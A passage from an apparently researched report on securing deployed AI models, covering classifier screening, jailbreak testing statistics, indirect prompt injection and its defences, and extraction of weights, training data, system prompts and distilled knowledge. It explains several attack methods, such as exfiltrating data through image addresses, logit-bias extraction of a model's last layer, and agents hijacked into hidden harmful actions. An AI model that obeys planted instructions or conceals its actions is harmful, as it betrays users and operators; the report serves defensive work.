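Here a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The system averages over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds almost no computation. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, it would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would take about 8 billion. Probes and separate classifiers also tend to make different mistakes,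 so the second stage combines their scores.

| System | Computation (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

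The final system sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

The savings in computation are convincing, but the other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but their own copy of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%. The evidence for better robustness is also thin. If the final system had been as weak as the old one, 198,000 attempts would have exposed 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also report in a footnote that outside experts, with much effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system in the third row.

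Later work confirms that a determined attacker can get past screening. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), one automated attack evaded the deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts across three Claude models, and the jailbroken models lost less than 5% of their ability. Screening keeps out casual attackers and requires determined ones to use more resources.

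The picture firm could train a similar probe because it has its model's weights, unlike a developer using another company's API. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both now screen with a probe first, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) cites monitors that the research company Goodfire deployed on the open-weight Kimi K3. These probes and monitors all guard language models, so the firm would have to test whether a probe works on its picture generator. Ready-made screens also exist, such as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a constitutional classifier, but its weights are public, so attackers can practice evading it.

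### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large service receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the low end of the range that Lee assumes. Its classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones, roughly the 2025 figures. Then

true alarms = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950,

false alarms = 9,999,000 × 0.004 ≈ 40,000.

Only about one alarm in 43 is correct, and 50 harmful requests still get through. Harmless requests are so common that even a decent classifier, with a small error rate on them, raises far more false alarms than correct ones. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

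| Share of requests that are harmful | Caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.4% | 950 | 40,000 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.05% | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.01% | 800 | 1,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 0.4% | 95,000 | 39,600 | 71% |

Whether 2.3% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking one request is mild, since an honest user can reword it. But Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false alarms was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher may be blocked every day. Suspending an account after a single alarm would be much worse, because the service would punish users for about 42 honest requests for each harmful one.

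Sending every alarm to a person is hardly possible at this scale. Reviewing 41,000 alarms a day at one minute each takes about 680 hours, the work of 85 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewers who see 42 innocent requests for each harmful one will probably start to approve requests without looking closely. The work is also distressing, and Kelley and colleagues list the emotional toll on reviewers among the long-standing problems of child safety work.

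The operator can raise the threshold. In the third row of the table, this lets 150 more harmful requests through each day and flags 39,000 fewer harmless ones. Using one threshold for every kind of content is rarely the best choice. The picture firm could set a low threshold for sexual images of children, accepting many false alarms, and a high one for gore.

Counting the alarms from each account also helps. If an honest customer sends 20 requests and each has a 0.4% chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8%, but the chance of three or more is about 1 in 14,000. Someone who sends five harmful requests sets off at least three alarms 99.9% of the time. These figures assume that alarms are independent, which the chemistry teacher's are not, so a person should review the account before the firm closes it.

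Checking alarms is easier for a small operator. With 10,000 requests a day and the same rates, it would get about one true alarm and 40 false ones, which one employee could check in a morning. A free picture site probably attracts a larger share of harmful requests than 1 in 10,000, so it would have more alarms to check, but a smaller share of them would be false.

### How much a failed attack proves

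The easiest way to test a screen is to run a published collection of jailbreaks through it, but the result will usually overstate how well the screen works. Its makers have probably trained it on those attacks or similar ones, and real attackers look at what the screen blocks and then try something else.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed inputs, scored how close each came to success, and used the best to propose more. All twelve defences failed, most on more than 90% of attempts. Two that had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks let through over 95% of the adapted ones.

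Four of the twelve defenses were separate filters like the ones the firm might buy. Three failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. In these tests the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which shows whether a change to the input is helping. The firm should tell users only that it has refused a request, and never return a score. This slows attackers but doesn't stop them. On a selected group of tasks, the more than 500 people in an online contest collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search.

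Despite these results, Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one layer of defence against unsophisticated attackers. They deliberately put no tight limit on the attacker's computing budget, so they measured whether an attacker could break each defence but not how much computing power that would take. Many of their tests also concerned instructions hidden in third-party content, which is a different problem from a user's own jailbreak.

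Sometimes every attack in a test fails, and the operator wants to know how much that proves. If each attack succeeds with probability p, then n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 test attacks all fail, the operator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

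The larger problem is that the bound applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test. Timm and colleagues found that 18 of 1,000 random combinations (1.8%) were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 231 of 500 combinations chosen by an expert (46%). For Grok 4.5, the share rose from 6.3% to 77%. The expert had not tuned the combinations to a particular model. An adaptive attacker also uses each refusal to choose the next attempt, so the success rate rises during the attack and there is no fixed p.

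Models in which testing found no universal jailbreak may still have some. Even if fewer than 0.3% of the 100 million possible combinations work, that could be up to 300,000. Timm and colleagues also left out all attacks that adapt to the target, because of their cost, and they present their standard as a minimum that doesn't guarantee security.

### What a launch test should report

A launch report should first describe what the attackers knew, because a claim that a screen "blocked 99% of attacks" means little without that information. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, those who see its scores, and those who see only its output. Attackers can practise on the picture firm's public model and may know which screen the firm uses, so testers should get the model, the screen, and a description of how the layers fit together.

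The report should give the testing budget in people, hours, requests and money. It should list failures as counts with their totals, and say how many different methods produced them, because fifty forbidden pictures from one method may need only one repair. It should also give the share of harmless requests that the same settings refused, both in ordinary traffic and among requests that look suspicious, such as those for medical drawings or paintings of nudes. Testing with one setting and launching with another makes both the failure counts and the refusal rates useless, as the 2025 figures from Anthropic showed.

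To take an invented example, an entry for the firm might record that four testers, who had the model's weights and a full description of the screen, made 9,000 requests over 120 hours and obtained 14 forbidden pictures by five methods. It might also record that the screen refused 31 of 10,000 ordinary requests. A reader could use figures like these to judge whether the service is ready.

Someone also has to judge which answers count as failures, and automated graders make mistakes. Timm and colleagues compared their grader's results with human judgements of 600 answers. The grader wrongly labelled 2.3% of the harmless answers as successful jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the firm's grader misses the same share, 1,000 clean results count as only about 764, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.39%. People should check a sample of both the apparent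 failures and the apparent passes.

Two published schemes can make such reports easier to compare. MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, measures the gap between a model's safety score in normal use and its score under attack. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it gives, its scope and how easily people can use it. The second scheme suits text better than pictures because a forbidden picture doesn't give anyone a new capability.

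Testing continues after launch, because the model, the screen and the attackers all change. HaloGuard's developers work in seven-day cycles, in which outsiders attack the screen for four days and the developers spend three retraining it on the successful attacks. Retraining can make a screen worse in other ways. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk, describes a sensible rule under which a retrained screen goes live only if it still catches as much as before and its false alarms stay within a set limit. The firm should also publish an address where people can report ways past the screen. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only makers of leading models with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

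### Whether to offer fine-tuning

All of this assumes that the model stays as the firm tested it. Customers often ask for fine-tuning on their own examples, which changes the same weights that produce the model's refusals. The GPT-3.5 experiment showed that a customer can remove those refusals for almost no money. The change lasts across requests, whereas a jailbreak has to work again each time.

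Checking a customer's training examples for forbidden content catches only the obvious cases. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training*, training a model on bad behaviour in one area can make it behave badly in others, so examples about one subject may weaken refusals about another. OpenAI's researchers found that the effects of training on good behaviour can spread in the same way, which may give providers a partial remedy.

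If the picture firm let customers train the model on their own style, the feature would accept any pictures, including twenty photographs of a colleague. The resulting adapter could then draw that person from a prompt that doesn't name them, and the prompt classifier would not flag it.

If the firm offers fine-tuning anyway, it should keep its screens outside the model, where a customer's training can't alter them. A probe reads the model's activations, which fine-tuning may shift, so the firm would have to recheck it for every adapter. Each tuned version should pass the same refusal tests as the original before anyone can use it, and only the customer who made it should have access. The firm could limit fine-tuning to businesses it has identified and offer everyone else a menu of styles that it trained itself.

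The firm's model is a public download, so people can fine-tune it themselves even if the firm doesn't offer fine-tuning. Refusing to offer it only keeps the altered versions off the firm's machines. Even a well-screened service can help people alter models. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes research in which fine-tuning open-weight models on harmless answers from guarded commercial models closed up to 71% of the gap in harmful capability. A screen that judges one output at a time would have no reason to block those answers.

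## Instructions hidden in documents, web pages and images

In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a picture. Screening users' requests doesn't help when an honest user asks the model to read a page containing such instructions. A poisoned chat template also adds hidden instructions, but the attacker has to get a file onto the operator's server, whereas an injection needs only text that the model will read.

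### Why the model can't tell a page from an order

Suppose the travel company's assistant can summarise hotels' web pages, and a customer asks about one hotel. The hotel has written on its page, in white text on a white background, that every summary should end by praising the breakfast. The company's software reduces the page to plain text, so the colour disappears and the sentence looks like all the others. The assistant may then end its summary by praising the breakfast, which the customer takes for something the assistant found.

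The software joined three texts into one sequence of tokens: the system prompt s, the customer's request u and the page d. The model then computed, for each token of its reply,

p(next token | s, u, d, reply so far).

Any token in s, u or d can affect this probability, and nothing in the calculation prevents the model from following instructions in d instead of only describing them. The software can mark the start and end of the page with reserved tokens that the page's author can't forge. But these markers are also tokens, and only training makes the model treat the text between them differently.

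Deleting every instruction from the page wouldn't work either, because the summary should include some of them, such as the hotel's request that guests ring the bell after ten o'clock.

Words printed in a photograph can also work as instructions, because a model that reads images turns them into lists of numbers and processes these together with the text. A filter that checks only typed text will miss these instructions.

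### Wrong answers and wrong actions

Planted documents can make even a service that only writes text give wrong answers. *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 paper, describes an attack on systems that search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the prompt. It reports that five planted texts per question, in a collection of millions, produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The size of the collection gave little protection because each planted text only had to match one question well. The texts didn't have to contain instructions. A false statement was enough, because a model that repeats it is still doing what the user asked.

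*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found a similar weakness in industrial document tasks such as customs classification and quality inspection. Of 3,000 injections, 1,953 succeeded (65.1%). Those that falsified a value succeeded most often, 74% to 97% of the time depending on the task.

A text-only service can also leak its context, which for the travel assistant includes booking records. The reply goes only to the customer, so the attacker needs another way to receive the data. If the chat window automatically loads pictures from web addresses in the reply, an injected instruction can get the model to put the data in an address on the attacker's server. The customer's browser then sends the data to that server when it tries to load the picture. The company can prevent this by not loading outside pictures in replies.

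If the model has tools, injected instructions can make it take actions. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) may open files, run code or move money before anyone reviews what it is doing. In InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark, attacks succeeded 24% of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, though both the model and the attacks are now old. Injected text can also make a model do a lot of useless work, which raises the operator's bill.

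### Measured rates for current models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, most of them from 2025, over three weeks. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and, usually, leave no sign of it in the final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email got the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

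Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents calling tools, 3.13% against agents operating a computer through screenshots and 2.51% against coding agents. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to force, so real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt. Although few attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

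Most figures for 2026 models come from their developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from its own automated attacker and from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers the previous model, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for the older Claude Opus 4.6, including repeated attempts on an agent with a graphical interface.

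| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacker, average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 2.0% | The Decoder |
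| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards | VentureBeat |

Models have clearly improved, but the lowest reported failure rates may understate the risk. OpenAI trains its models on injections written by the same family of attacker that it uses in its own test, so Gray Swan's results are better evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar attacks. Even if a model has no failures in 129 independent scenarios, its true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

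The 17.8% success rate for one attempt against Opus 4.6 understates the risk from repeated attempts, but extrapolating from it overstates that risk. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always. The actual figure after 200 was 78.6%, so attacks apparently never succeeded in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. An operator should find out which of its own tasks belong to the second group, because an average doesn't show this.

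Comparisons between companies are less reliable. The Gray Swan figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may not come from the same set of attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trained against Claude models, which may affect how well it works against other models. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

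Other researchers' tests found higher rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across the models tested. Newer models weren't always safer, as attacks succeeded 12.6% of the time against GPT-5.4 but 8.4% against the older, smaller GPT-5-Nano. A low rate can also mean that a model lacks the skill to do what the attacker wants. In *I-HITL* (2026), some Qwen and DeepSeek models tried to carry out the attacker's task but couldn't finish it, and the researchers counted these runs as failed attacks. Attacks succeeded at least once against seven of the ten models in that study, but never against a Claude model.

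### Training the model to rank instructions

Some defences train the model to ignore instructions from the wrong source. In an instruction hierarchy, the developer trains the model to prioritise the system prompt over the user's messages, and the user's messages over anything a tool returns. Two research methods, StruQ and SecAlign, put reserved markers between instructions and data and train the model on documents with planted instructions. StruQ uses example answers that ignore the planted instruction, while SecAlign uses pairs of answers and trains the model to prefer the one that answers the real request.

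OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-Red, to write prompt injections, and then used them to train GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red private because the model would be useful to attackers.

An operator who can't retrain the model can use spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text to help the model recognise it. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses it together with other protections. A service with a single task could also use Jatmo, which trains a base model only for that task. The base model has never learned to follow instructions in general, so a planted instruction is much less likely to work. The picture firm might be able to build a captioning model this way.

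With these defences, the model can still do every task it could before, but they all depend on it responding correctly to text the attacker wrote. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which attacks adapted to eight defences against indirect injection got past each one more than half the time. Participants in the Gray Swan competition also successfully attacked a SecAlign model from Meta.

Dziemian and colleagues found signs that the problem extends beyond badly trained models. One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models in the competition 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An operator testing its own service should therefore use attacks that have worked on the strongest models.

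Ranking also does not protect against false statements. A model that ignores every instruction in documents will still repeat a wrong cancellation date from the hotel's page.

### Limiting what the program can do

The second group of defences limits what an injection can do if it succeeds. Developers can build these defences around a commercial API without the provider's help.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, uses two copies of a language model and an ordinary program that runs between them. Suppose a customer asks the travel assistant to email her the last day on which she can cancel her June hotel for free. The first model, called the privileged model, sees her request and the list of tools, but never the hotel's page. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

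```
booking = find_booking(customer, "June")
page = fetch_page(booking.hotel)
date = read(page, "last day for free cancellation")
send_email(customer.address, date)
```

An interpreter, ordinary software and not a language model, runs the plan one line at a time. It finds the booking and fetches the page. For the third line, it calls the second model, known as the quarantined model, which reads the page and returns an answer. This model has no tools and can't add a step to the plan.

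The interpreter also labels each value with its source. The address came from the company's customer records, and the date came from the hotel's page. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against rules the company has written and stops the call if it breaks one. For example, a rule might allow text from a hotel's page to go only to the customer who asked for it.

Suppose the hotel's page contains an instruction to send the customer's other bookings to a stranger. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only return a strange answer in place of a date. The plan has no line that sends bookings to anyone, so the stranger never receives them. The customer may still get a wrong date, because CaMeL protects the choice of actions but can't ensure that the page is accurate.

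*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which limits the system resources a program can use. A sandbox that lets a program send email will also let it send stolen data in a plausible email, whereas CaMeL checks where the contents came from. The paper also finds a weakness in CaMeL's interpreter, because some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow. A simpler, purpose-built language would allow stronger guarantees. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting and two other common defences on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, but completed somewhat fewer tasks.

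CaMeL can't express tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the steps, such as "do whatever my manager's email asks" or "follow the instructions on the airline's page to claim my refund". The privileged model would have to read the email or the page before writing the plan, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. The company could write fixed plans for the most common cases, such as a refund form with known fields, but it would have to refuse the rest or handle them another way.

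Progent is less strict than CaMeL. It lets the model choose its tools but checks every call against a policy, such as one that allows refunds only to the card used for the purchase and only up to the purchase price. This suits tasks that CaMeL can't plan, though an injection can still cause any action the policy permits. Microsoft's FIDES, like CaMeL, controls where information may flow.

RobustRAG protects answers drawn from several documents. It gives the model each passage separately and then combines the answers, so one bad passage can't influence how the model reads the others. With simple voting, suppose the right answer gets a votes and the next most popular gets b. Each passage the attacker replaces can take at most one vote from the right answer and add one to the rival, so the right answer still wins with m replaced passages if

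a − b > 2m.

If ten legitimate passages would split nine to one, the majority answer still wins after an attacker replaces three of them. But even if all ten would agree, five planted passages are enough to force a tie, and *PoisonedRAG* used five. The guarantee therefore depends on limiting how many passages one author can get into the results.

### A rule for choosing

For each tool, the operator should assume that whoever wrote a malicious page already controls the model, and work out the worst they could do. If the worst outcome is a wrong sentence that the user can easily check, a well-trained model with spotlighting and output screening is probably enough. If it is a payment, a deletion, a message to an outsider or the release of somebody's records, the operator has to enforce the limit outside the model, however well the model does in tests. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts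 that training has made injections much harder, but he still wouldn't deploy a system in which one could do irreversible damage, even after 6,000 failed attempts to break it.

Some useful tasks won't fit within such a limit. For these, the software should block each risky action until a person approves it. Telling the model to ask first is not a substitute. In OpenAI's tests on ambiguous office tasks, which were not injection tests, adding a confirmation policy to the instructions reduced unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The approval screen should show the recipient and amount from the tool call itself, because a hijacked model may describe the action falsely.

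By this rule, the picture firm needs only the lighter defences for its captions, because the captioning model has no tools or secrets and the worst result is a bad caption. It needs stronger ones if it lets a customer publish captions straight to an online shop, or lets the model look up earlier uploads. The travel company can use the lighter defences for summaries of hotel pages, but it should put cancellations and refunds behind fixed plans or a policy check.

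### Log entries that reveal an attack

Successful attacks in the competition usually left no trace in the final reply, so checking the reply alone will miss most of them. The record of tool calls can show what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues note that these records are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. Software therefore has to check them first, which it can do only if the service stores the relevant entries.

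| What to log | What suggests an attack |
|---|---|
| Every outside text in the prompt, with its address, the time and a copy | Several new, similar passages that all answer the same question |
| The user's request next to every tool call | A call that the request gives no reason for |
| The origin of each value in a call | A recipient or account number that appears in a web page but not in the request or the company's records |
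| Every call that a policy blocked | Repeated blocks after the model reads the same document |
| The final reply next to the list of completed actions | An action that the reply leaves out |
| Web addresses in replies | An address that contains part of a customer's data |

For example, the travel company's log might show that a customer asked for a summary, and that the model read a hotel's page and then tried to email an address found only on that page. Writing a summary doesn't require sending an email, so the company can block the call and search for other conversations that included the same page. Some alarms will be false, because a customer who asks the assistant to write to the hotel will also produce a call with an address from the hotel's page. The log should therefore include the customer's request, so that the company can tell the two cases apart.

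An injected instruction that only changes the model's answer leaves no suspicious tool call. To find the injection, staff have to compare the answer with the text the model read. The company should keep its own copy of that text for as long as it keeps the answer, because the page's author can remove the instruction as soon as it has worked.

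## Limiting what can be copied out through the interface

Every answer leaves the operator's control, even when the request breaks no rule. A user who collects enough answers may be able to work out part of the model's weights, recover documents from its training data, reconstruct the system prompt, or train another model to do the same work. How easily they can do this depends partly on the interface, which, as Zhou and colleagues point out, determines whether an outsider sees only text or also log-probabilities, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and response times.

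### Weights

A language model ends its work on each token with the same step. It has reduced the text so far to a list of h numbers, the hidden vector, and it multiplies this by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden vector

The software then converts the scores into probabilities. The model's width, h, is much smaller than its vocabulary. Meta's first Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

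Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that this difference in size gives away the width and most of what there is to know about W. A toy model with five tokens and a width of two shows why. Suppose three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). The attacker sees only the last three columns:

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
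|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| sun | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| map | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| tea | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 5 |

The third column is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because every column comes from only two hidden numbers. The stacked answers therefore have rank 2, meaning two independent columns, and this rank equals the model's width.

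With a real model, rounding errors hide the exact pattern, so the attacker computes singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the largest drop came after 2,047 values. The method estimated a width of 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose official width is 768. The researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

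The same columns nearly reveal W. The first two columns give the attacker the rows (1, 3) for "cat", (2, 1) for "dog" and (3, 4) for "sun". These rows differ from the true ones, but in both versions the row for "sun" is the sum of the other two. In general, the attacker recovers W × G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. More queries can't determine G, because a model with W × G as its last layer and suitably adjusted hidden vectors would give identical answers.

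No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned every score. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens. But it also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, a feature meant for steering the model's choice of words. By adding a large bias B to four obscure tokens, a customer could push them into the top five beside the model's own favourite, and then subtract the bias again:

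score of token − score of favourite = (log-probability of token − B) − log-probability of favourite

Each query revealed four scores this way. Finding a model's width, h, takes slightly more than h prompts, with slightly more than h scores for each, so finding a width of 2,048 takes about 2,048 × 2,048 / 4 queries, or about a million.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models. Finding ada's width cost $1, and extracting its whole last layer cost $4. For babbage, the figures were $2 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. The researchers didn't extract the last layers of those two, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

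The attack recovers only a model's last layer. In the largest first-generation Llama, that layer held 32,000 × 8,192 parameters, about 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. The attack matters more as an example of how a customer can extract information by combining two features that are harmless separately.

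OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues list several ways to do this. Removing the bias setting would stop the attack but would also break legitimate programs that use it to control the model's output. Replacing the setting with a list of banned tokens would preserve some of those uses and still stop the attack. Forbidding customers to combine the bias with log-probabilities would make the attack about ten times as expensive but wouldn't stop it, since an attacker could still find out how much bias each token needs to become the model's most likely output. An operator can also pad the last layer with small random components so that the model looks wider than it is.

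A small operator can leave log-probabilities out of its API and add them for business customers who ask. Those customers can use the scores to identify low-confidence answers and to check more easily which model is answering. The firm that generates and captions images risks less than most from this attack because its base weights are public. If its private adapter doesn't change the last layer, the attack reveals only weights that anyone can download.

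### Training data

A model trained on many copies of the same text may store parts of it word for word. Further training to behave as a chat assistant makes the model less likely to reproduce that text, but does not remove it from the weights.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) showed that ChatGPT could be made to reproduce text memorised from its training data. The researchers gave it a repetitive task that made it stop responding like an assistant and produce memorised text about 150 times as often as usual. For about $200, they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages, some containing people's contact details. They identified memorised passages by searching a large collection of web text for identical runs of at least 50 tokens. ChatGPT soon began refusing the task, but the memorised text remained in the model.

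Some later commercial models could reproduce most of a book. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang gave four models from 2025 the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim, without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a jailbreak and then reproduced 95.8%. GPT-4.1 needed about twenty times as many jailbreak attempts and stopped after reproducing 4%.

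Newer models have replaced all four, and few texts have as many copies online as Harry Potter, so these figures are weak evidence of how easily someone could extract a private letter that appeared once in the training data. They are more useful as a warning to operators who fine-tune, because a fine-tuning set is small and the model usually goes through it several times, which makes memorisation more likely. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI after GEMA, a German music rights society, showed that simple prompts drew the lyrics of nine songs from its models.

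Image generators memorise too, though apparently less often. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and other researchers generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion for each of the 350,000 captions whose pictures recurred most often in its training data. Each generation starts from new random noise, which normally gives a different picture, so a caption that keeps producing nearly the same one suggests that the model has memorised a training picture. Among the 175 million generated pictures, they found near-copies of about 100 training pictures.

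Much of the recent public evidence of copying by commercial image generators comes from lawsuits. Disney and Universal filed a complaint against Midjourney in June 2025 that included generated pictures of Darth Vader and Shrek. Drawing a famous character is easier than reproducing a particular training image, and the studios chose which examples to file, so the complaint can't be used to estimate how often Midjourney copies training images.

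Removing duplicates before training is the most direct remedy, but only whoever trains the model can do it. The picture firm can't do this for its downloaded model and doesn't know everything the model was trained on. It can test its own adapter by generating a few hundred pictures for each caption in the adapter's training set and comparing them with its illustrations. An operator of a text service can block replies that share a long run of words with its private documents. This filter misses lightly altered copies and can also block legitimate quotation, such as when a traveller asks for the exact wording of the cancellation terms.

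Differential privacy adds noise during training to guarantee mathematically that no single example can change the model much, though this usually makes its output somewhat worse. Hiding log-probabilities also helps a little, because a model tends to assign unusually high probabilities to text it has memorised, and an attacker can use them to tell real extracts from invented text. A company that must never reveal a document to outsiders should keep it out of the training set of any model that outsiders can use.

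### System prompts

The system prompt reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the user's question, so the model can repeat, translate or summarise it. Training the model to keep the prompt private helps, and a filter can catch replies that contain long stretches of it. A user can still ask many narrow questions and work out most of the rules from the answers. Response times on shared machines can sometimes reveal a prompt too.

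Zhou and colleagues note that developers increasingly treat system prompts as intellectual property. A developer can reasonably try to keep the wording from competitors, but should not rely on it staying secret. Suppose the travel company's prompt contains the password to its booking database and a line allowing refunds of up to £200 without a receipt. Anyone who extracts the prompt can try the password and request a refund just under the limit. The password belongs in the server's settings, where the booking software can use it without showing it to the model. The refund limit belongs in the refund software, which can enforce it even if customers know what it is.

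Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its own Claude apps, so a prompt can evidently do its job after everyone has read it.

### The distillation disputes

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Providers call it an attack when someone collects the answers in bulk in violation of the terms of service. The copier doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the service is designed to give users answers.

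In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning; grading other models' answers; rewording politically sensitive questions |
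| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 21% | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for very little of the total. The average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would hardly have helped. Resellers supplied much of the access. One ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

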